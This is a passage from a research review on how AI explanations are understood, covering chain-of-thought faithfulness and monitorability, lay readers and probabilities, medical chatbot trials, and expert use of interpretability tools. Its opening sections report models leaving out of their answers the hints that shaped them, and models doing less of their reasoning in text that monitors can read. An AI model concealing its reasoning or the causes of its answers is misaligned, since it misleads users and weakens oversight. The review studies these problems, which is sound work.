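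Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. A rough keyword search found that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. Young describes this as models suppressing the acknowledgment, which goes beyond the evidence. The prompt asked for exactly one answer, so a short reply with no explanation would also count as leaving out the hint.

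### What a missing hint proves

A chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse the two, since any short text must leave out most of a network's calculation. They took chains of thought that had failed a hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings the answer changed more than a fifth of the time, and in one setting 60% of the time, so the text had helped produce those answers even though it left out the hint.

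Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer the same question many times. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 4B had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was in a technical label attached to the question, extra attempts made little difference for the smaller models. One weakness of the study is its automated judge. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it missed 69% of the texts that did mention it. They therefore repeated two of their tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

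Their objection is sound, but it helps a researcher more than a user. A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually reads one answer, not 16. An answer that leaves out what changed the advice misleads the patient even if every sentence in it is true.

### Explanations that predict

Planted hints are also artificial. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of behaviour that arose without them. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real conversations, and had an AI agent pick out odd responses and rerun the prompts with edits. For example, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts it gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts,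 so the names had been causing it.

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help somebody predict how an edit to a conversation will change it. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. In some trials the agent could also use one of three tools that read a model's activations, such as a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. One tool, which describes activations in sentences, stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

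These tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide a particular behaviour, so the result may depend on the kind of behaviour. The researchers also tested models that write a chain of thought, and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from reading it. The agents could not try the edits themselves, because that would have given away the answer. Ordinary users can. If they want to know whether a model would have said the same thing had they not mentioned their age, they can ask again several times without it, which gives better evidence than any explanation the model writes.

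### When a model needs its written reasoning

The strongest argument for reading chains of thought applies to tasks that a model cannot do without them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base it on how language models pass information along. For each token, the calculation runs through the layers once, from first to last. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, can run at most 61 layers in sequence before it has to write a token. Later tokens can use intermediate results from earlier ones, but a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token, so any sequence of steps too long for one pass through the layers has to go through the text.

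Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of writing out reasoning from a model's propensity to do so when it doesn't need to. On easy tasks, readers rely on this propensity alone, and further training could remove it. Even when a model must write out its reasoning, the text might carry information in a form that people cannot read, or omit some of the reasoning that matters. New designs could also let models reason at length without words.

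Korbak and colleagues suggest two experiments to test whether a model's written reasoning matters for a given task. One is to make the model answer without writing any reasoning and see whether it fails. The other is to corrupt the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. They also suggest testing whether a monitor that reads the reasoning catches the model misbehaving.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did the corruption experiment. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

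| Kind of question | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics questions had errors in numbers and the others had errors in words, so the rows are hard to compare. But when the researchers put wrong numbers into a harder kind of arithmetic problem, 64.5% of the answers were wrong, about 16 times the rate for the easier mathematics. This supports the view that written reasoning matters more when a task is hard for the model. It does not show that the text is a full account, and a model that is bad at a task may also be bad at noticing mistakes. A right answer after an error is also ambiguous, because the model might have ignored the text or read it and corrected the error. The estimated share of cases in which it ignored the text ranged from 4% to 89%, depending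 on the judge's instructions.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that the step from the reasoning to the answer tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain of the answer. Models are often uncertain on hard questions, so the reasoning text may be least complete in some of the cases where it matters most. The study also found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, so a correct answer is not evidence that the stated reasoning is faithful.

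As models improve, they also need written reasoning for fewer tasks. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that OpenAI's models reason better without writing anything down as their basic ability to predict text improves. Reinforcement learning can also give models more control over what their chains of thought contain. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought. In September, safety researchers had said that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). In December, the British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in the institute's own tests of unreleased models, several of the properties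 that make monitoring possible are weakening.

One response is to track how informative the text is from one model to the next. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score each chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). This takes few resources, but an invented argument could score well on both if it is fluent and complete.

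### What people find clear

Human readers have the same difficulty. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared four kinds of reasoning text for questions about events that overlap in time: DeepSeek-R1's own chain of thought, another model's summaries of it, that model's after-the-fact explanations, and correct steps that a simple program produced by picking out the relevant facts from the passage. They trained four small models on each kind of text and had 100 people rate the texts, 25 for each kind.

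Text can help train a model without being easy for a person to follow. DeepSeek-R1's own text was the most useful for training three of the four models, but people rated it lowest, at about 3.4 out of 5, and found it the most tiring to read. The program's steps got the highest ratings overall, between 4.56 and 4.86, but were among the least useful for training.

A text can be useful for training without being faithful, so the experiment does not show that the unpopular text was the more faithful record. It does show that the ratings reveal little about faithfulness, since the text participants found clearest did not come from a language model's reasoning. Participants could not see any model's calculation, and the question about faithfulness was whether the text fitted the facts in the passage.

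Developers can also train a model to write text that people prefer. *R2IF* (2026) rewarded a small model for reasoning that matched its decisions, and eight readers' average rating of the reasoning's faithfulness rose from about 2.8 to 4.8 out of 5. The method may well have made the reasoning more faithful, but the readers could not have determined that from the text.

An explanation can be both clear and faithful, as the lender's scorecard is. With a complex model, though, a developer can make an explanation easier for a lay reader, for example by making it shorter, more orderly or more familiar in its terms, without changing the model's calculation.

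## Experiments with lay readers

People can rate an explanation as clear without understanding the output it explains, so researchers also need to test what people think an output means and what they do with it. A loan applicant who is told "73%" may not know what the number means. An applicant who understands it may still not know how reliable it is, and one who rightly trusts it may not know what caused it, such as a missed payment. Experiments have mostly tested whether people can understand an output and judge its reliability.

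### What a 30% chance of rain means

In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. They asked what a forecast of a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means and offered three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.

A 30% chance of rain tomorrow means that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. When people were asked to choose between this reading, rain in 30% of the region and rain for 30% of the time, about two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose correctly, but only between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did. The Europeans most often chose rain for 30% of the time, and they most often picked the correct reading as the worst of the three. When people answered in their own words, several thought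 that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 out of 100 clouds would be black.

Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecast more than the public. A percentage for a single event does not specify what it is a percentage of, so people fill that in themselves, and tomorrow's hours come to mind more easily than a collection of similar days. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct reading (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations sometimes made things worse, as when the Dutch weather service's website explained a chance of 30–70% as rain "In some places".

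The mistake hardly affected what people said they would do. On average, those who understood the forecast would take an umbrella on a one-hour errand if the chance of rain was at least 56%, compared with 51% for those who thought the forecast referred to the region. A person can therefore misread a probability and still use it sensibly, at least when a higher number means more reason to act under every reading.

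Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a case in which misreading matters more. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that 30–50% of patients had such problems, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. An applicant with a 73% chance of default could make the same kind of mistake by thinking that the lender expects 73% of the loan to go unpaid.

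### When most warnings are false

Medical tests and other warning systems add a further difficulty, because a reader has to combine several percentages. Suppose 1% of people have an illness. A screening tool flags 90% of those who are ill and 9% of those who are healthy. The chance that a flagged person is ill is:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%

The same facts are easier to follow as counts. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and the tool flags 9 of them. It also flags 89 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 98 people flagged, 9 are ill, so a flagged person has about a 9% chance of being ill. The tool catches 90% of the people who are ill, and somebody who knows only that figure could easily mistake it for the chance that a flagged person is ill.

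Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They show which group each number refers to and reduce the calculation to one division. The psychiatrist switched to similar wording, telling patients that out of every 10 people who took Prozac, three to five had sexual problems, and patients then seemed more at ease. This suggests that naming the group helps, but it is one doctor's impression, with no comparison group. Unlike users of a screening tool, the Prozac patients also did not have to combine several numbers.

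Counts can also mislead if they describe the wrong people. At a clinic where 100 out of 1,000 patients are ill, the same tool would flag 90 of the ill patients and about 81 of the healthy ones, so a flagged patient would have a 53% chance of being ill. That chance depends on how common the illness is among the people tested, so a patient who sees only the flag cannot work it out, however good they are with numbers.

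### How sure a chatbot seems

Chatbots usually answer without giving a probability, so users have to judge from the text whether an answer is likely to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

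In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models normally write. The researchers compared the participants' estimates of how likely each answer was to be right with the probabilities the models had assigned to their own answers. Participants could not see these probabilities. The researchers used the AUC for the comparison, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 for guessing).

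| Model | Type of question | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities contained much better information about which answers were right, but the explanations did not convey it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

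The overestimate may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its set correctly. Someone whose expectations were accurate for easier questions would have looked overconfident on these. This choice of questions would not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones within the set.

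In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that differed in length and in how confident they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while others gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them spot errors. Across the three models, people's average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference too small to show that the explanations did harm.

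People gave their lowest estimates after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates from cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy. No participant saw a full set of matched answers, so this analysis simulated the remedy but did not test it directly.

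Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge reliability, but it did not improve their answers. After estimating the chance that the model's answer to a multiple-choice question was right, participants chose an answer themselves, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to answer these questions alone, and they could not work out from a warning about one answer which of the other three was correct. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert.

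The three models are now old, and newer ones may write differently.

### Asking a chatbot for medical advice

Medical advice in plain language seems to spare readers from having to interpret numbers, and many people now ask chatbots for it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was wanting information before deciding whether to see a health professional.

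In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this use with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

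The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before answering) or a control group, whose members could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group, up to two per person. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

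| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot did much worse than the chatbots alone. In all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right action. The control group chose the right action about as often but was better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's answers would have included one.

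The gap for conditions is more striking than the gap for actions, but a patient's more urgent decision is what to do next. The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who followed them perfectly would still often have made the wrong choice. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than its users at choosing an action. Some of the failure therefore came from the models and would have occurred with any reader.

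### Where the conversations failed

Part of the loss occurred because participants gave the models incomplete information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 participants had left out important details in their first message. Seven of them added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's answer could be. Doctors learn to interview patients because patients often do not know which symptoms matter.

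More of the loss came after the models made their suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but at best about half as many final answers contained one. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose hardly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. Like the participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, they could read the text but could not tell which parts to believe.

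One participant held back a symptom and used it to test the model's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from errors. But one participant accepted advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care. Each saw only one conversation, so neither could have known that a small change of wording, or a different random draw of tokens, might have produced the opposite advice. Participants were not asked to explain why a model had given its answer, but this case shows that they would have had little evidence on which to base an explanation.

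Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Neither their results nor the models' scores on medical exam questions predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Developers therefore cannot find out how lay readers will interpret an output by testing it on another model.

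The trial has the limits of any test with invented patients. Participants received £2.25 each through Prolific and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. A person with a real headache knows details that a written scenario leaves out and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may be too frightened or ill to ask them well. It is therefore hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. The scenarios also described common conditions, which suited the control group because an internet search is more likely to find a common illness than a rare one.

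### Tests of newer models

Participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. A member of the research team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Those studies concern triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

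Tests on written cases without human users give conflicting results. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much care in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, ChatGPT models given an ordinary prompt recognised the two emergencies tested every time. They correctly identified only 13.4% of the cases that needed no professional care, and 88% of all their mistakes were recommendations for more urgent care than necessary. Two emergencies are too few to show that the models are safe, and the conflicting results suggest that the choice of cases and prompts matters a good deal.

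Neither result can show whether the communication problem has gone away, because a written case already contains the facts a patient might leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) raises this objection to medical tests in general. Before a model can recognise an illness, somebody has to turn a vague or misleading worry into a usable description. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plans. A newer model that did this well could remove much of the loss at the start of a conversation, although users would still have to choose among its suggestions.

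A larger trial may help settle how far the British results apply elsewhere. According to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial enrolled 6,360 people, compared AI assistance with an ordinary internet search, and finished in July 2025. Models from that period are also less advanced than current ones, so the trial would be better evidence about people in China than about the chatbots of late 2026.

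### Explanations and misplaced trust

Researchers distinguish trust, which is a willingness to depend on a system, from reliance, which is what a person actually does. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking with AI, notes that people may accept a wrong output because they trust the system too much, but also by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision. Survey answers about trust therefore do not show whether people can catch errors.

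*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A person relies on a system appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong. Counting good decisions can hide a failure to do this.

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, a user accepts 60 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The user therefore makes 70 good decisions, 60 by accepting right recommendations and 10 by rejecting wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 76 of the right recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones, and makes 78 good decisions. The explanations raise the total, but the user now catches two of the tool's errors instead of ten. Accepting every recommendation without reading it would have led to 80 good decisions.

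Text explanations seem to make people more likely to accept an AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports earlier findings that people often believe a long, plausible explanation without checking its facts or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations mainly when a user's trust is low, because the greater risk then is that the user will reject good advice. This might reduce under-reliance, but a persuasive explanation could still lead a doubtful user to accept a wrong answer.

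*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of helping people make decisions with AI advice. Written explanations improved how well people's reliance matched the quality of the advice, but the effect was small and not statistically significant. Visual explanations helped slightly, though people may have relied on them without checking whether the advice was right. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. Showing the AI's confidence helped people accept more of its correct advice and less of its incorrect advice.

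This agrees with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people respond sensibly to a plain signal of doubt. Lay readers need only take more or less care in response to a confidence level, whereas to use an explanation they must judge an argument in a field they may not know. But the signal is useful only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, which a lay reader can't verify from a single answer.

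Outside experiments, people may be cautious about a chatbot without checking what it tells them. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people on Prolific, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 said they had followed the advice, and 12 said they had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. These numbers are small, and people may misremember what they checked. Users who neither follow nor check an answer avoid the risk of over-relying on it, but they don't learn whether it was right.

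### The gist and the mechanism

Experiments that give lay readers more explanation may be giving them the wrong thing. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the American standards agency NIST, reviews psychological research on how people make decisions with numbers. It argues that people simultaneously store a detailed version of what they see and a gist, which is a simple version of what it means for them, and that they tend to decide by the gist.

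Broniatowski uses "interpretation" for the meaning that helps a person decide, and "explanation" for an account of the mechanism that produced the output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be an irregular flow of fuel, but the driver needs to know that the car should go to a mechanic. Similarly, if a weather model gives a 6.1342% chance of rain, someone who wants to go to the beach may read this as "essentially no chance of rain" and go. The four decimal places don't affect that decision. A meteorologist with access to the model might instead examine its weights, recognise the signs of a coming cold front and stay at home.

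The distinction helps explain why long explanations helped the participants so little. Details of a mechanism are useful to people with the background knowledge to check or repair it. Broniatowski concludes that a system should give people no more detail than they need for a decision, and that designers should suit its output to different kinds of user. Personality and skill affect how much detail people want. Even experts prefer to rely on meaningful interpretations, although they can make more use of the details.

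To give people the gist, somebody has to decide what the number means for them, and that depends on what is at stake. A 6% chance of rain hardly matters for a trip to the beach, but few people would dismiss a 6% chance of a serious illness. For a patient flagged by the screening tool, a fair gist would be "you are probably healthy, but you should have another test". A designer who reduced the 9% to "low risk" might lead some ill people to ignore the flag. The beach visitor's gist was similarly incomplete, because it was reasonable given the number but left out the cold front that the meteorologist saw.

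A gist does not always tell lay readers what they want to know. "Too risky to lend to" is enough for a loan applicant who only wants the result, but one who hopes to succeed next time also needs to know about the missed payment that helped cause the rejection. A lender can state that cause in plain language, though the statement may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

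## Experiments and field studies with specialists

Researchers have tested the common assumption that experts can understand outputs that are too opaque for the public. They have tested it with both model specialists, who are trained in machine learning, and domain specialists, such as doctors and chess players, who are trained in the field the output concerns.

### Data scientists and planted faults

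In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use an interpretability tool to look for problems in a model. The model used American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants worked with a generalized additive model, whose curves they could read directly. The other five used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to explain a collection of decision trees. Everyone received a printed tutorial. The researchers had planted faults in the data, based on problems that other data scientists said they encountered at work.

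To create one fault, the researchers changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average in the data. Analysts often fill in missing values with the average. Suppose the data contain 200 people who really are 38, and 60 of them are high earners. If another 240 high earners are wrongly recorded as 38, the share of high earners at that age rises from 30% to 68%. The model learns this pattern, so a chart of its predictions by age has a spike at 38.

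The chart accurately represents the model, so the explanation is correct. To find the fault, a reader has to question why earnings jump at 38 and fall back at 39, and then ask how the ages got into the data. Four of the 11 participants found the fault.

| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
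| Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 applied to the present | 10 of 11 |
| Ways to improve the model, judging from 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The highest score is weak evidence about the tools, because the researchers asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and a data scientist can answer that without looking at a chart.

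Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced visualisations. Participants also leaned towards deploying the model after noticing something suspicious, and even after seeing explanations that the researchers had deliberately made nonsensical. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

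### Why a tool can make an expert worse

The 2020 study had no group working without a tool. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added such a group in an experiment with 119 people experienced in machine learning. All participants answered questions about a dataset and a model. Some had only the usual code, while others also had charts from an additive model, charts from SHAP, or one of two interactive tools. People with the charts spent about a fifth as much time as those with only the code, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

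In an example from the paper, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic, and the question is which change would reverse the prediction. Lowering the fare or adding two family members would reverse it. Raising the passenger's age to 70 would not, because age has a different effect in first class. A chart suggests otherwise by showing that older passengers were less likely to survive, but it averages over all passengers and so hides this dependence, just as a single weight could not show that *x*1 sometimes raised the output of the two-neuron network and sometimes lowered it.

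The researchers attribute the errors to satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough. They had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder. Participants reported more mental effort with those tools, but their answers were still inaccurate.

Experience with machine learning did not prevent the problem either. This is compatible with the earlier finding that experienced data scientists were warier of nonsensical explanations, since people who recognise nonsense can still accept a plausible mistake. Less confident, more sceptical people tended to answer more accurately, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is better grounds for another experiment than for a recommendation.

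### Base rates again

Model specialists can also have trouble with the calculation that makes medical screening results hard for patients. *Weight of evidence* is a way of writing that calculation as a sum:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + weight of the evidence

In the earlier screening example, 1% of people were ill, so the log-odds of illness before the test were ln(1/99), or −4.6. The tool flagged 90% of ill people and 9% of healthy ones. A flag is therefore ten times as likely for someone who is ill, and its weight is ln(10), or 2.3. Adding the two gives −2.3, which converts to a 9% chance of illness. A reader who looks only at the positive weight will conclude that the person is probably ill.

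*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) tested a tool based on this idea in interviews with ten machine learning practitioners. Most used it successfully, but they struggled with prior class probabilities, the starting figures like the 1%. The paper concludes that even experienced practitioners need a well-designed tutorial. Unlike patients, practitioners can at least look up how common each class is in the data and redo the calculation.

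### Explanations inside organisations

In 2020, organisations mostly used explanation methods to help their own developers find faults in models. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) reported this in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* after a workshop with 33 people, of whom 15 developed machine learning systems, nine worked in policy, six in law and three in design. Little of the research on explaining models had reached regulators, customers or other outsiders.

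Developers did not always know how to use explanation methods either. One participant said data scientists knew of the methods but were "clueless about how to use" them. Another said that a language model had confused Paris Hilton with Hilton Hotels and the city of Paris, and that the organisation had no procedure for data scientists to expose and correct such errors. These are anecdotes from people who chose to attend a workshop on the subject, so they can't show how common the problems were. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) still described most uses of explanation methods as serving engineers rather than the people who use the finished systems.

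### The same explanations for two audiences

Ehsan and colleagues showed identical explanations to people with and without a background in AI. The first group were 96 American students on a university AI course, and the second were 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they commented on them.

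One robot gave reasons in ordinary language. Another just announced its moves, for example "I will move right". The third displayed unlabeled Q-values, which are numbers that estimate the future reward from each possible move. If the values for up, down, left and right are 1.2, 3.4, 0.7 and 2.9, the robot moves down. The values show which move the robot's method rates highest, but not why.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. The AI students found the announcing robot easier to understand than the numerical robot but ranked the numerical robot as more intelligent. The lay group preferred the announcing robot on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Overall, the students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice those of the lay group.

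The two groups had different reasons for respecting the numbers. Some lay participants couldn't understand the numbers and took this as a sign of a superior mind. Students assumed that numbers meant a logical method, and many thought they could use them to repair the robot if it failed. The students had recently taken exams on reinforcement learning, the method used to train the robots. A small minority worked out that the robot picked the move with the highest number, and even fewer guessed what the numbers measured.

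Overall, participants liked the robot that gave reasons best. A separate language system had written the robot's comments to resemble what a person might say while making the same moves, so they did not record the robot's calculation. Participants did not know this and could not tell from the videos.

Students are not working engineers, and the two groups came from different places, so something other than AI training may explain part of the difference. The study also measured impressions rather than understanding. Within those limits, it suggests that some technical training can increase a person's trust in an output without enabling them to interpret it.

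### Doctors with a second opinion

Doctors can often examine the same evidence as a model and reach their own conclusion. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They read them first without the model, then with its prediction, and then with both the prediction and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction.

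| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, prediction and highlighted areas | 88.5% |

Across all 875 readings, the prediction added about 45 correct answers. The highlighting added about seven more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the steps always came in the same order, some of the improvement may have come from looking at the scan again.

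It makes sense that the highlighting had little effect. A map can show a surgeon that a certain patch influenced the prediction, but she still has to decide whether the patch is a tumour, as she did without it. The map would be more useful if it showed that the prediction depended on something irrelevant, such as a label at the edge of the image.

Doctors can like an explanation that does not improve their decisions. In a survey described in the same review, 97 clinicians rated another image-highlighting method highly for understandability and trust, but a survey cannot show whether they would make fewer mistakes with it. The reviewers judged only eight of 51 studies to have a low risk of bias, so the evidence on explanations for doctors is weak even in areas with many papers.

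Some positive results also come from tests that were too easy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anyone who accepted all of it without reading the explanations would have got every case right, so the gain in accuracy does not show that the explanations helped people evaluate the advice.

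A fairer test includes wrong advice. In a 2021 trial described in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, half of the 22 doctors received an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each of 16 cases, and in eight cases the list omitted the correct diagnosis. Researchers can also test the explanations this way. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which the developers of an insulin-dosing system shuffled the explanations for ten cases, so that each factor appeared with the wrong contribution, and did not tell the clinicians. If clinicians do as well and feel as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

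### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

A doctor's judgement is a useful check on a model about as good as the doctor, but less useful when the model is much better. Chess is a clear case of this, because programs have beaten the best human players for decades and players can measure the quality of a move.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read from its activations. The overlap may be smaller in the parts that matter most for strong play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. Either the deeper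 layers represent the game in a less human way, or the human concepts are still there in a form that the detection method misses.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations of the game. The researchers compared the activations for the continuation it preferred with those for worse ones it had considered. They then searched for weights to apply to the activations that scored the preferred continuation higher at each step. The search minimises the sum of the weights' sizes, which pushes most of them to zero.

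A toy version with three neurons and two steps shows the idea:

| Step | Activations in the preferred line | Activations in the worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 4, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, −1, −1 |

Suppose the preferred line must score at least 1 higher at both steps. The smallest weights that achieve this are 0.5, 0 and 0, so the concept depends only on the first neuron. The third neuron alone could not meet the requirement, because it is more active in the preferred line at step 1 but less active at step 2.

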